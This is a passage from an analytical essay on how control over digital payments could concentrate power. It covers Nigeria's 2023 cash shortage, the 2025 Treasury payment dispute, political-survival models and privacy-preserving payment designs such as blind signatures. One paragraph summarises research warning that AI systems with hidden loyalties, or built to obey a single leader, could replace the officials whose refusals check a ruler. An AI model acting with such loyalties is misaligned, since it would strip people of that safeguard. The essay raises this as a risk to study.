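The discount can even be zero. Volunteers in Germany buy asylum seekers' supermarket vouchers at full price, so an asylum seeker who finds a volunteer loses only some time. But resale works only if buyers have unrestricted money, which the volunteers have because the card rule applies only to asylum seekers. If a government restricted everyone's money in the same way, nobody would have ordinary money to offer for the vouchers, and the discount could become very large.

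The model leaves out savings, which a freeze can also block. If the journalist has 10,000 in the bank, the controller can threaten to block that sum on top of the monthly income. A missed payment can also do much more harm than the loss of the same amount of money, for example when a tenant who is one month late loses their home.

The same loss also puts more pressure on some people than on others. If rent and food cost the journalist 1,200 a month, losing 600 is unpleasant but bearable. If they cost 1,700, the same loss leaves the journalist 300 short every month, and giving in may look like the only choice. A controller can therefore coerce a poor person with a smaller threat than it would need against a rich one.

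How much someone can recover also depends on the people who help them. If the state also blocks the cousin's account, or threatens to, the 400 may disappear. American sanctions work partly this way, since banks in Europe protect themselves by refusing sanctioned judges' payments.

### Nigeria runs out of banknotes

In early 2023 Nigeria's central bank caused a cash shortage that affected almost everyone, at a time when it was also offering a digital currency, the eNaira. In October 2022 the bank had announced new versions of the three largest banknotes and said the old ones would stop being valid on 31 January 2023. People rushed to deposit their old notes, but the bank supplied far too few new ones. Cash in circulation fell from about 3.3 trillion naira in October to about 1 trillion at the end of February.

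Dowd calls this an assault on cash meant to promote the eNaira, but promoting it seems to have been one aim among several. The governor of the central bank did say it would issue more eNaira to complement the new notes. He also wanted to bring hoarded cash back into banks and make ransom payments harder, and President Buhari hoped to limit vote-buying before the February elections.

Under the model, a shortage of cash reduces what people can recover outside the banking system. Nigeria's cash shortage had this effect by raising the fees for withdrawing money. Many Nigerians get cash from small agents with card terminals, who normally charged about 2%. In the worst weeks some charged 20% or more, so a person with 10,000 naira in the bank might get 8,000 in notes. People accepted this loss to get money that a market trader would take.

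Trade suffered badly, especially in food markets where few sellers could take electronic payments. Transfers often failed because the banks' systems couldn't handle the extra traffic. The economy grew by 2.3% in the year to the first quarter of 2023, compared with 3.5% in the previous quarter, and farm output shrank by 0.9%. Nigeria's statistics office blamed the cash shortage for the slowdown.

The eNaira gained millions of wallets but didn't replace the missing notes. In March 2023 the central bank put the value of eNaira transactions at 22 billion naira, or about 1,700 naira ($4) for each of the 13 million wallets. That was roughly 1% of the value of the notes that had left circulation. People turned much more to bank transfers and private payment apps such as OPay and PalmPay. Even when cash was scarce, the government could not get most people to use its preferred payment system.

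Private payment systems offer only limited protection, because the central bank has authority over them too. In November 2020, after protests against police brutality, the central bank obtained a court order freezing 20 accounts linked to the protesters. If the state had wanted to cut a Nigerian off from payments in early 2023, that person would have found it harder than usual to live on cash, whichever payment app they had been using.

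In February 2023 crowds attacked banks and blocked roads in several cities. The states of Kaduna, Kogi and Zamfara sued the federal government, although all three governors belonged to the president's party. On 8 February the Supreme Court temporarily suspended the deadline, which the central bank had moved to 10 February. A week later President Buhari announced that, of the old notes, only the 200-naira notes would remain valid. On 3 March the court ruled that all the old notes were valid until the end of the year, and ten days later the central bank told banks to comply with the ruling. The old notes later became valid indefinitely.

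Nigeria's rapid withdrawal of cash failed largely because it hurt too many people at once. Market traders, farmers and the president's own allies could all complain about it without shame. Closing one journalist's account doesn't provoke the same mass reaction. If a government removed cash from a whole country and then excluded selected people from payments, the first step would be far more unpopular than the second. Nigeria suggests that the first step is hard to sustain when it happens within a few weeks.

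### What people can fall back on

Cash is the simplest alternative, but someone with a frozen account first has to get it from an employer who will pay in notes or a friend who will withdraw money for them. Many landlords and nearly all online shops won't accept it, and cash savings are easy to steal. The Dutch, Austrian and Finnish authorities advise households to keep cash for emergencies, suggesting roughly €70 to €100 per person, enough for about three days. That would help during a power cut but is far too little for someone excluded from payments for a year.

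Foreign currency is useful when a person's own government controls the payment system. After hyperinflation destroyed the Zimbabwean dollar in 2008, people traded in US dollars before the government made this legal the next year. But someone who has to buy foreign currency through a bank still depends on the banking system. Prost can't buy US dollars, or some other currencies whose exchange passes through American banks, so colleagues from Africa and South America have trouble sending money home. People who already have money abroad have a much better alternative, and they are usually richer.

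People whom banks refuse to serve can use cryptocurrency instead. During Nigeria's 2020 protests, the Feminist Coalition raised donations in bitcoin after it lost access to ordinary payment services. In February 2021 the central bank ordered banks to close accounts used for cryptocurrency trading. Nigerians then traded cryptocurrency directly with one another, using bank transfers that looked like any other payment. The central bank lifted the ban in December 2023.

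The hard part of relying on cryptocurrency is usually turning it into food or rent. Supporters of the Canadian protest raised about 21 bitcoin and gave much of it to drivers. The police sent lists of bitcoin addresses to trading companies, which made it risky for drivers to exchange the coins for dollars. Bitcoin's price can also fall sharply in a week. Dollar stablecoins avoid that problem, but their issuers can freeze them. A person with some technical skill and a trusted buyer could probably live partly on cryptocurrency, but few people have both.

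Barter needs no payment system, but each side has to want what the other has. A plumber may be able to trade a sink repair for bread, but not for electricity. When barter grows, people tend to invent a new money to get round this problem. During Argentina's crisis of 2001–02, perhaps two million people joined barter clubs, most of which used their own paper credits. The credits lost most of their value once organisers printed too many and forgers copied them.

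Help from relatives is probably the most common alternative and often the best. Gu, the Chinese debtor who used his parents-in-law's bank cards, lived rather well. Relatives don't need technical knowledge, and a government can't ban families from sharing meals. People who have no family, or a poor one, don't have this alternative. Payments between relatives also appear in the ledger, so the same records that show who belongs to a banned group can show who is supporting them. In the American case, officials revoked the visa of one sanctioned judge's daughter, which could give a family doubts about a relative's work even if it never sent that relative any money.

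These alternatives work better together than alone. Someone might pay for food with cash from a sister, accept bitcoin from supporters abroad and owe the landlord a few months' rent. They would still spend much of their time arranging payments that other people make in seconds, which would leave less time for organising a strike or writing articles. So even if the alternatives provide enough to live on, the controller may still get some of what it wanted.

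### Fewer notes in people's pockets

One objection to relying on people's ability to leave a payment system is that cash, the main alternative, is disappearing. In the euro area, people used cash for 52% of their payments in shops in 2024, down from 72% in 2019, according to European Central Bank surveys. Cash made up 39% of the value of those payments in 2024. In the United States, cash fell from 26% of all payments in 2019 to 14% in 2024. In Sweden, people use cash for about a tenth of purchases in shops.

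These figures overstate the loss of exit in one way, because they measure how people choose to pay, while exit depends on how they could pay if they had to. Someone who always uses a card can switch to cash if the shop still takes it. About €1.6 trillion in euro notes is in circulation, or roughly €4,500 per euro area resident, although roughly a third to a half is probably held abroad and the rest is very unevenly spread. People evidently keep a good deal of cash that they don't use for shopping.

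When most people choose not to use cash, it can become impossible for others to use it. A shop that takes three cash payments a day still has to keep change, count the till and carry the notes to a bank, and the owner may decide that this isn't worth the trouble. Banks remove cash machines for similar reasons, which makes cash less convenient and reduces its use further. Laws can slow this process by requiring shops to accept cash. Without them, customers who have no other way to pay can lose the option because of decisions by people who weren't thinking about them.

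The spread of payment apps does not make up for the decline either, since one government may be able to give orders to every company involved. Guillou's American cards were useless to him however many he had, whereas a single European card network could have made a real difference. A person's protection depends mostly on how many of their ways to pay are outside the control of whoever wants to exclude them. A digital euro might add one for someone in The Hague under American sanctions, but probably not for a euro area resident whose own government wanted to exclude them, except perhaps in its offline form.

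Speed also matters. Nigerians rioted because their cash vanished within weeks and everyone knew who had taken it. Swedes mostly stopped using cash over two decades, largely by choice, and had no similar reason to protest. A government that waited for cash to fade could face much less resistance than Nigeria's did, and by then fewer people would remember, as Guillou does, how to live without electronic payments.

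## From control over payments to concentrated power

Someone with no other way to pay depends on whoever controls the payment rail. That controller may depend on thousands of people who could refuse to help. Premise 4 is that the system needs only a few people to run it.

### Supporters and staff

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues, starts from the premise that every ruler needs a "winning coalition", the people whose support keeps the ruler in office. In a democracy the coalition is roughly the voters needed to win an election, while in a military dictatorship it may be a hundred officers. The ruler picks the coalition from a larger pool, the "selectorate".

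Rulers have the most freedom when they need few supporters and can easily replace them. A ruler with $10 million to spend on support can give 100 officers $100,000 each. A million voters would get only $10 each, so it makes more sense to win them over with roads and schools. If the 100 officers come from a pool of 10,000 equally eligible people, an officer who backs a rival has about a 1% chance of a place in the rival's coalition, and so will probably stay loyal.

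Most of the people who would run a payment sanction are staff whose political support the ruler doesn't need. But the ruler does need their work, because no payments would be frozen if bank clerks everywhere stopped processing the orders. The ruler needs both work and political support from soldiers, who carry out orders and can also remove the ruler.

Anyone seizing power has so far needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep working, and some coups have failed because they refused. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could replace many of these people. A leader whose AI systems did this work would not have to persuade people to do it. Davidson and his co-authors worry about AI built to obey one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most capable systems.

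Their argument is largely a forecast about armies, governments and AI companies. Refusing payments is easier to automate than soldiers' work, because it takes only an entry in a database. One objection to the forecast is that a ruler who replaces staff with AI comes to depend on the engineers who train and maintain it, and on the AI obeying. Developers might also train AI systems to refuse such a ruler's orders.

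### Five jobs in a payment sanction

An older sanction on, say, everyone who gave money to a banned union needed at least five kinds of worker:

| Job | What can replace it | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Informer, who reports the donors | The ledger, if they paid electronically | Report cash gifts and private meetings |
| Analyst, who works out who belongs to the group | A search of the ledger, or a model | Check for errors, if the government cares about them |
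| Official, who decides whom to restrict | AI could propose the names | Give the order |
| Bank clerk, who turns the customer away | The authorisation function | Keep the software running |
| Police officer, who punishes those who pay anyway | The refusal itself | Deal with people who protest, steal food or won't leave a home |

Much of this reduction happened before modern AI. No clerk looks at an ordinary card payment, and anyone with access to a ledger can search it for a union's account number. AI mainly replaces the analyst, by saving staff time in review, and it may replace some of the informers, but the official and the engineers are still needed.

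The number of people affects the chance that somebody refuses. If each person decides independently,

```
chance that nobody refuses = (1 - chance that one person refuses) ^ number of people
```

If each person has a 2% chance of refusing, independently of the others, 100 clerks would all obey about 13% of the time, and five officials about 90% of the time. But people copy one another, so refusals would tend to happen together or not at all.

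The effect of a refusal also depends on where the person works. Haupt, the mayor of Josbach, could help only one Jewish family, because officials elsewhere kept following orders. In a system run by five people, a single refusal might stop the whole system. But a ruler can far more easily choose five people for their loyalty, and replace any who disappoint, than do the same with 10,000.

### A rating that mixes decency with obedience

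A ruler could also get ordinary citizens to enforce compliance. The economist Jean Tirole's *Digital Dystopia* models a state whose only tool is a public rating of each person. Each person chooses whether to treat others well and whether to comply with the government. People differ in how much they enjoy helping others and how much they dislike complying. They want others to think they are decent, but they don't care about one another's politics.

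The government sees whether people behave well and whether they comply, but it publishes a single rating, which is good only for those who do both. A landlord who sees a bad rating can't tell whether the applicant damages flats or criticises the government. Critics therefore lose some of their reputation for decency, and some people comply to avoid this loss.

Suppose people's taste for helping others, `v`, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Behaving well lowers a person's payoff by 1 but adds `v` in satisfaction. A good rating is worth 0.5, the gap between the average `v` of people with good ratings and that of people with bad ones. Everyone dislikes complying, which lowers their payoff by 0.2.

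```
rating covers decency only:       behave well if v - 1 + 0.5 >= 0         so v >= 0.5
rating covers decency + loyalty:  do both if     v - 1 + 0.5 - 0.2 >= 0   so v >= 0.7
```

With the first rating, half the population behaves well and nobody complies. With the second, 30% do both and 70% do neither. The government gains some obedience, but fewer people behave well because a good rating is now harder to earn. In Tirole's model, only a government that values obedience highly enough will choose the second rating.

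The method fails in several circumstances. Relatives and close friends already know how someone behaves, so they ignore the rating. Private companies could publish ratings that leave out politics, and most people would find those more useful, so the government has to keep such companies out of the market. The government also has to rate people by a known rule. If officials gave their critics bad ratings out of spite, the ratings would carry no information about decency and nobody would consult them.

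Tirole then lets the state take away the good rating of anyone who mixes with dissenters, so people drop their dissenting friends. This punishment also works best where ties are weak and few people are inclined to dissent, though it can break close ties in a society that has both weak and close ones.

The state can also add economic penalties, such as higher prices or a ban on certain purchases. Tirole thinks these suit only goods sold to a named person, such as plane tickets and hotel rooms, because people can resell other goods. A payment block applies to anything the target tries to buy, even bread, although a friend can still buy the bread for them. The block also works when the neighbours sympathise with the target, because the operator can enforce it alone, whereas the rating depends on millions of people consulting it and acting on it.

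Tirole calls the paper an exercise in "(social) science fiction" and does not claim that any government has reached this point.

### What Chinese police bought after protests

There is some evidence on whether AI surveillance reduces the number of enforcers a government needs. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with local governments' purchases of facial recognition. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, purchases by its police and other security agencies rose by about 0.2 standard deviations the next quarter.

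Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which makes protests more likely on some days than on others, to test whether facial recognition reduced unrest. In areas with one standard deviation more facial recognition, the effect of weather that favoured unrest was about a quarter smaller. It was cut by about half where the police had also built up their stock of surveillance cameras. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, and neither did facial recognition bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools.

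The police also hired fewer people in the year after a purchase, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. This partly supports premise 4. Software seems to have replaced some patrol work, but someone still had to read its output, and most of the weather's effect on unrest remained.

The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and the areas that bought more may have differed in ways the study's checks missed. Facial recognition also differs from a payment block because the police still have to visit the people it identifies.

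### Who could stop a payment at the US Treasury

In January 2025, a dispute in Washington showed what one official can achieve by refusing. The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service makes most federal payments, including pensions, tax refunds and government salaries. It makes each payment after another agency certifies that the payment is proper.

President Trump ordered a pause in foreign aid on his first day in office. On 24 January Daniel Katz, chief of staff to the incoming Treasury secretary, asked the department to stop automatically processing certain payments from USAID, the foreign aid agency. He also wanted access to the payment system for Tom Krause, who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team. Polantz and Mattingly reported the emails in *Musk associates sought to use critical Treasury payment system to shut down*, citing a source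 who knew of them.

David Lebryk, a career civil servant who was acting secretary, refused. He wrote that he doubted the Treasury had the legal power to block a payment once an agency had certified it. He suggested that the State Department, which oversees USAID, withdraw the payments itself, and raised the question of personal liability. Krause answered that Lebryk might face liability for not complying.

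The department put Lebryk on leave, and on 31 January he announced his retirement, Fortune (2025) reported. Krause got a senior post overseeing the payment system, according to The Jackpot's *DOGE Deputy to Oversee Powerful Treasury System as Musk Demands Cuts*. Lebryk later told NPR (2025) that his oath to the Constitution mattered to him to the end.

Lebryk's refusal mostly changed how the money was stopped. *Affidavit of Vona Robinson* (Robinson, 2025), by a career official at the bureau, describes the sequence of events. On 26 January Treasury leaders approved a plan to flag USAID's payment files for the State Department. The next day the State Department decided to intercept the files before they reached the Treasury, much as Lebryk had suggested. A few USAID files arrived on 4 and 5 February with permission to proceed, and the bureau paid them, but no more had arrived by 11 February.

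On the day Lebryk announced his retirement, the bureau received orders to look for payments from four other accounts, three of them for refugee programmes. Career staff searched for the files by hand, and Marko Elez, a DOGE engineer, later helped automate the work. State Department officials then decided whether each payment should go ahead. On 7 February they reviewed and released four refugee files. Three days later, one agency withdrew one of its payments that was under review.

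Robinson said that DOGE's work had not caused the bureau to miss any certified payment. She made the statement for the government's defence in a lawsuit, but she made it under oath and was a career civil servant. Her statement is hard to reconcile with Musk's announcement on 2 February that DOGE was shutting down payments to contractors, including a religious charity that helped refugees.

Officials also told Congress that DOGE's access was "read-only". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined this access in *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (GAO, 2026). One DOGE employee had access to three payment systems. MeriTalk reports GAO's finding that the bureau had also mistakenly given the employee temporary permission to create, change and delete data in one of them. GAO found no sign that anyone used this permission.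 According to GovExec (2026), the employee could also see the systems' source code and had never finished the required security training.

A second DOGE employee had no login but could ask the bureau's staff to show them any payment data. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) says the bureau could not list what this person had seen. Audit logs are of little use for detecting when someone views data on a colleague's screen.

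Nineteen states sued on 7 February, and the next day a judge barred political appointees and DOGE staff from the payment systems. On 21 February a second judge, Jeannette Vargas, replaced that emergency order with a longer-lasting injunction on access to sensitive data. The states had also asked her to stop DOGE from developing ways to halt payments. According to SDNY Blog, she declined because the harm they had shown was the possible disclosure of their bank details.

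Vargas let one DOGE employee back in that April and others in May, provided they went through training and vetting, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Trump*. Law360's *NY Judge Dismisses States' DOGE Treasury Data Access Suit* reports that the court dismissed the case in September 2026 because DOGE no longer existed and the states had not alleged that anyone had cancelled money due to them.

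This evidence is mixed for premise 4. A handful of appointees could not simply switch off the payments they disliked, because one agency certified payments and another made them. When one man refused, they had to find another route. But they found it within three days, he was gone within a week, and career staff followed orders to do much of the remaining work. The dispute also concerned the government's own spending. The operator of a ledger holding everyone's money might not need a second agency's approval.

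### When people live on transfers

Rulers also need the public less when their revenue doesn't come from taxing it. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Governments funded by oil often neglect their citizens, because they don't need a healthy, educated workforce to tax. Drago and Laine fear that governments and companies will have the same reason to neglect people once AI does most of the valuable work.

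If a government blocked the payments of 100,000 people who each paid $5,000 a year in tax, and they could no longer work, it would lose $500 million a year. If AI had already taken their jobs, AI companies paid the taxes, and the state gave each person $20,000 a year, blocking the same people would save the government $2 billion a year. They also couldn't put pressure on the government by going on strike.

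They would also have fewer ways to leave, because someone who lives on transfers has a single payer, while a worker who loses a job can look for another employer. In the exit model, nearly all of that person's income would come through one payment system. Whoever set the conditions on the money could threaten most of what the person lived on, using the same restrictions that Australia puts on part of some people's benefits.

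This is a forecast, and it depends on wages largely disappearing. Dependence on the state also does not always make people weak. Pensioners in rich democracies live largely on public money, and governments treat them with great care because they vote. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, though it had strong institutions before it found the oil. A country where most people lived on transfers could make the payments a right, without conditions. The danger is greatest if people lose their wages and their political influence at the same time, or if the payments start as a temporary programme that officials can alter.

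### Who might hold the controls

The controller doesn't have to be a government:

| Controller | What it can block | Who could refuse or overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| A state | Payments on every rail it regulates | Courts, legislators, payment companies and its own staff |
| A faction within the state | Whatever its members have access to | Superiors, colleagues and courts, once they notice |
| A card network or stablecoin issuer | Payments on its own rail | Regulators and its own staff |
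| A company whose AI agents pay for people | Purchases that users leave to the agent | Users who pay for themselves, and regulators |

A state has the widest reach but usually needs the most people, unless its courts and legislature already obey it. A faction needs very few. The five people behind Henan's red health codes had no authority for what they did, and the city soon punished them. A faction might still do lasting damage if it acted at the right moment. If it blocked an opposition party's accounts in the last week of a campaign, the party would lose the chance to spend that money before the vote, even if a court restored it afterwards.

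Card networks and stablecoin issuers can exclude people without a court's permission, though those people can often pay some other way. These companies become much more dangerous when a government directs them, as the sanctioned judges in The Hague found. The government then combines its legal power with the power of the few people who make the company's decisions.

A company whose AI agents shop and pay for people could restrict what they buy more easily than a bank could. Banks struggle to apply rules about goods because they see only the total, whereas the agent puts the basket together and has the details of every item. Instead of refusing a purchase, the agent could never suggest a particular newspaper or shop. The user may not notice, and one change to the agents' instructions could affect millions of users.

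Companies already let their own interests shape the advice they give. Tirole points out that Booking.com's default ranking of hotels depends partly on whether a hotel pays its commission on time, which hardly matters to guests. He also models a platform that decides what voters learn about politicians and uses this to win favours from the politicians, such as weaker regulation. An agent company could favour certain shops in the same way, and might put pressure on officials too. It still could not use force, and users who distrusted it could do their own shopping. But its power would grow if shops stopped serving customers without an agent.

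### Soldiers, taxes and leaks

Control over payments doesn't amount to concentrated power by itself, because the ruler still needs people who are willing to use force. No government has yet replaced its soldiers with machines. When Canada froze the Ottawa protesters' accounts in 2022, the police still had to remove the protesters from the streets. If a government blocked payments for very large numbers of people, those who couldn't buy food might take it, and stopping them would also require force.

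Control over payments can reduce how often a ruler has to call on soldiers and police. If a few hundred organisers can't rent a hall or buy train tickets, they may never bring a crowd together. The ruler could also use this control on the soldiers and police themselves, since they are paid through the same banks as everyone else. An officer who refused an order could be left with no money the same day. Trying this on many officers at once would be risky, because unpaid armies have often mutinied.

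A second objection is that rulers who tamper with payments damage their own economy. During the Treasury dispute, Fortune reported, Senator Elizabeth Warren warned of a possible global financial crisis, and the Treasury's payment system pays the interest on American government debt. The risk of such damage protects large groups of people but gives little protection to an individual. The United States cut about a dozen international judges and prosecutors off from ordinary payments without any visible harm to its economy. The more precisely a government can target its restrictions, the less this risk will deter it.

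Insiders can also leak information or commit sabotage. CNN had the substance of Lebryk's emails within about two weeks. The leak was useful because journalists could publish it and opponents could go to court. A Chinese or Russian official could not count on either. Sabotage is harder to judge because successful saboteurs leave little evidence. Any large payment system needs skilled engineers, and some of them could make a blocking rule fail in ways that looked like an ordinary bug. If AI takes over more of the maintenance, fewer people will be in a position to leak information or sabotage the system.

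The remaining objection, that governments had this power long before programmable money, is correct, as Nazi Germany's blocked accounts show. It weakens premise 4, because most of the clerks who ran those accounts did their jobs. A government that replaces such people with software may therefore gain little extra obedience. It would act faster, spend less and no longer depend on the few who might have refused. The effect of losing those few depends on where they worked. If a baggage scanner had replaced Haupt, one more family would have lost its savings, whereas without Lebryk the Treasury might have stopped the payments that weekend.

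## Payment designs that hide who pays

A ruler can replace an official who refuses an order, but would find it harder to get round a payment system that receives no information about who is paying. The test `payer in BLOCKED` from the food-grant example needs a name or account number to look up. Premise 5 is that technical and legal limits would not stop those who control payments. Cryptographers have been designing technical limits of this kind since 1982, when the American computer scientist David Chaum described a way for a bank to sign digital coins without seeing them.

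Chaum's coins protect people well against payment rules that target them by name, but much less against rules that apply to everyone's coins, such as an expiry date. They also don't stop a bank from refusing to issue new coins.

### Signing through the envelope

The technique is called a blind signature. BIS's *Project Tourbillon* (2023), a report on two prototypes based on Chaum's idea, compares it to a notary's embossing stamp. A person writes a serial number on a sheet of paper and seals the sheet in an envelope, and the notary presses the stamp through the envelope. The person then throws away the envelope and has a stamped document with a number that nobody else has seen.

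The digital version works with remainders. "Modulo 33" means dividing by 33 and keeping only the remainder, so 40 becomes 7. In a toy example, the bank publishes the modulus 33 and the exponent 3, and keeps the exponent 7 secret. Raising a number to the power of 7 and then to the power of 3, modulo 33, gives back the original number, so anyone can use the public 3 to check a signature that the bank made with the secret 7.

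Suppose the payer's coin has the number 5 and the payer picks 2 as a random blinding factor:

```
payer blinds the coin:   5 × 2^3 = 40       leaves  7   (the bank sees this)
bank signs:              7^7     = 823,543  leaves 28   (the bank returns this)
payer unblinds:          28 / 2  = 14                   (the signature on coin 5)
anyone checks:           14^3    = 2,744    leaves  5   (it matches the coin)
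```

The payer multiplies the coin by the cube of the blinding factor, 2. The bank's secret exponent undoes the cube and leaves a single factor of 2, which the payer divides out. When a shop later sends in coin 5 with the signature 14, the bank can tell the signature is genuine. But it saw only 7 and 28 during the withdrawal, so it can't tell whose withdrawal the coin came from.

More computing power wouldn't help the bank, because the 7 fits other coins equally well. For example, coin 10 with blinding factor 16 would also have produced a 7. This is why the BIS describes the anonymity of its simpler prototype as unconditional.

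A real bank uses a modulus hundreds of digits long, because anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the secret exponent. A real wallet also puts the serial number through a hash, a one-way scrambling function, before blinding it. Without the hash, a forger could choose 4 as a signature, cube it to get 64, divide by 33, and present the remainder, 31, as a coin the bank had signed. With the hash, the forger would also need a serial number that hashes to 31, and with a full-size modulus such a number is practically impossible to find.

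The bank can't read a coin's value through the envelope either, so it uses a different secret key for each denomination. BIS's prototypes had coins worth 1, 2, 4 and 8. A customer who withdrew 15 got one of each, and the bank took 15 from the customer's account. To pay 10, the customer spent the 8 and the 2. The remaining 4 and 1 couldn't make 2 or 3 exactly, so the app exchanged the 4 for a 2 and two 1s.

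### Catching a copied coin

A digital coin is a file, so it can be copied. Suppose Ana pays a bakery with coin 5 and then tries to pay a bookshop with a copy. The bakery's bank sends the coin to the central bank, which checks the signature and finds that coin 5 isn't on its list of spent coins. The central bank then credits the money and adds the coin to the list. When the bookshop's bank sends in the same coin, the central bank refuses it, so the bookshop doesn't hand over the book. The central bank doesn't need to know who Ana is, but both shops have to be online.

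Some designs let shops accept coins offline and let the bank identify afterwards anyone who spent a coin twice. In a simplified version, Ana's account number is 1,234 and her coin contains a random number, 5,000. Each shop asks for either the random number or the sum of the two. If Ana spends the coin once, she gives only one answer, and neither 5,000 nor 6,234 alone reveals her account number. If she spends it twice and the shops ask different questions, the bank can subtract 5,000 from 6,234 to get her account number. Real designs repeat the test many times so that the two shops will almost certainly ask different questions at least once.

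Senn, Judmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, compared 36 payment designs and found that twelve lift a payer's anonymity only after the payer double spends. In two others, an honest user could lose anonymity by accident when the system caught somebody else.

The list of spent coins also keeps growing. Senn and colleagues estimate that at the worldwide rate of about 110,000 payments a second, even a compressed list cleared once a year would need about 20 terabytes of memory. Clearing the list lets people spend the same coins again unless the operator first stops accepting them. The operator therefore has an engineering reason to make coins expire, even if it doesn't want to discourage saving.

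### What Tourbillon tested

The BIS tested its prototypes with four fictional banks, a central bank and phone apps for shoppers and merchants. The shopper's bank knew who had withdrawn money, how much and when. The merchant's bank knew what the merchant had earned. The central bank saw coins and totals but no personal data. The merchant didn't learn the shopper's name from the payment.

Banks would meet the rules against crime much as they do now, by checking customers' identities when they open accounts and monitoring merchants' income for signs of money laundering or tax evasion. International standards include a "travel rule", which requires some payments to carry the payer's details. BIS warned that the rule could hinder payer anonymity but did not resolve the legal question.

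With more and faster servers, the simpler prototype handled about 2,450 payments a second, up from 250, and each payment took about a second. Senn and colleagues think a retail CBDC may have to handle hundreds of thousands of payments a second. BIS also tested a type of blind signature that should withstand future quantum computers, which could break the ordinary kind. With these signatures, the simpler prototype handled only 11 payments a second, and each took more than five seconds.

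Theft of the central bank's secret key is a bigger weakness. A thief could use the key to sign coins that looked genuine, and the bank might notice only when unusually large sums came back. BIS's second prototype dealt with this by listing every coin the bank had issued and not yet taken back, so a forged coin would be missing from the list.

Listing coins at withdrawal could reveal who owned them, so wallets first sent them through a mix network of five computers, each of which shuffled a batch before passing it on. One honest computer is enough to hide the order. But the second prototype was more complicated, and its anonymity was weaker, because someone who could see withdrawals and payments over many batches might be able to match them statistically.

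Customers carry some of the risk too. Neither prototype keeps a record of who owns which coin, so a person who loses a phone that isn't backed up presumably loses the money on it. In the simpler prototype, a dishonest merchant could also claim that a payment never arrived, and the customer would struggle to prove otherwise.

### GNU Taler and the visible payee

GNU Taler is free software for payments that builds on Chaum's coins. It hides the payer from the operator but not the payee, and it works only online, according to a comparison in *Digital Euro*. A customer withdraws coins from an identified account, and a shop has to hand them in to get its money. If a customer pays a plumber 200, the tax office can see that the plumber earned 200 but not who paid.

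*Digital Euro* presents this as an answer to central banks that say they must identify payers to fight crime, because checks on withdrawals and visible income would work equally well. Goodell and colleagues make a similar case against the US Federal Reserve's 2022 paper on digital currency. They say the Federal Reserve overlooked the option of identifying people when they obtain the money, as a bank does when it pays out cash, but not when they spend it. They also suggest limiting how much people can withdraw instead of how much they hold, which would need no record of what was in anyone's wallet.

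Anonymity for payers protects spending much better than earning. If readers and employers paid the Russian journalist's income of 2,000 a month in coins of this kind, nobody could use the payment records to list the readers. But the journalist would still have to hand the coins in through an account in their own name, which the state could freeze. If the journalist had 300 in coins on a phone when that happened, they could still spend those 300 but couldn't reach the rest of the money.

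The operator could likewise close an opposition party's account and so stop every donation, but it couldn't tell from the payments who had donated earlier.

### Proving a limit without showing the amount

A blind signature hides the payer, but no one can check how much one person has spent in a month, because nothing connects that person's coins. Zero-knowledge proofs can make this check possible, because they show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a customer can prove that they are over 18 without giving their date of birth.

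In a family of designs that started with Platypus in 2021, each user's wallet keeps its own account record, and the operator signs the record without being able to read it. Suppose Ana's record has a balance of 900 and spending of 300 this month, against a monthly limit of 1,000, and she wants to pay 50.

1. Her wallet writes a new record with a balance of 850 and spending of 350, and seals it with a cryptographic commitment, which hides the contents but prevents her from altering them later.
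2. It produces a proof that the operator signed her old record, that she has done the subtraction correctly, that the balance is not below zero and that her spending is not above 1,000.
3. It reveals a one-time reference to the old record.
4. The operator checks the proof and makes sure it hasn't seen the reference before. It then signs the new record and adds the reference to a list, so Ana can't go back to the days when she had 900.

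The operator learns that somebody has made a valid payment, and roughly when. In the most private designs, it doesn't learn the payer, the payee or the amount. The limit works only if each person can have only one wallet, so somebody has to check identities when people join. Otherwise, Ana could open ten wallets and spend 10,000.

Some designs also let an authority uncover a suspect's payments. The wallet encrypts the details and attaches them to the payment, and several bodies can each hold part of the key. If three of five agencies had to agree, a minister couldn't uncover the payments alone. Contrary to premise 4, cooperation would then be necessary, but only if one person can't appoint the heads of all five. Goodell and colleagues are sceptical of special access for authorities in general, and point out that security researchers have rejected it as dangerous for about 25 years.

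These designs are slow. Senn and colleagues say that complex rules take far too long to prove with well-established cryptography, while the faster methods are too new to be widely trusted. In simulated tests, Platypus handled fewer than 1,000 payments a second. Hamilton, a prototype that uses pseudonyms but leaves amounts and links between payments visible, handled more than a million. The tests used different equipment, so this comparison is only rough. In some designs the payer, the payee or both must also finish one payment before starting another. Restricting the payee in this way would be a problem for a supermarket with twenty tills.

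Many of the efficient methods need secret numbers to set up the system. Somebody has to destroy those numbers afterwards, because anyone who kept them could create money without being noticed. The cryptocurrency Zcash reduced this risk by having several people each contribute a secret, so the system is safe if at least one of them destroyed theirs.

### The BIS's Hong Kong prototype

The most recent central bank experiment with these tools is the second phase of Project Aurum, which builds on an earlier prototype. BIS runs it with Hong Kong's central bank and two research institutions in the city. According to BIS's *Project Aurum Phase 2*, a bank verifies each user, who then pays under a pseudonym, and zero-knowledge proofs hide the details of the payment so that each party gets only the information it needs.

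BIS's summary *Project Aurum 2.0* (13 October 2026) concludes that payments can satisfy regulators without routinely exposing sensitive information, though stronger privacy may make them slower, more complex and less programmable. BIS describes the result as an exploratory prototype and a basis for more experiments, so it is still far from money that a central bank could issue to the public.

The wider research is similarly cautious. *Privacy-enhancing technologies for digital payments* (Auer, Böhme and colleagues, 2025), a BIS working paper, found zero-knowledge proofs promising but still limited in security and computing capacity. It also recommends more modest protections, such as storing less data and making misuse visible.

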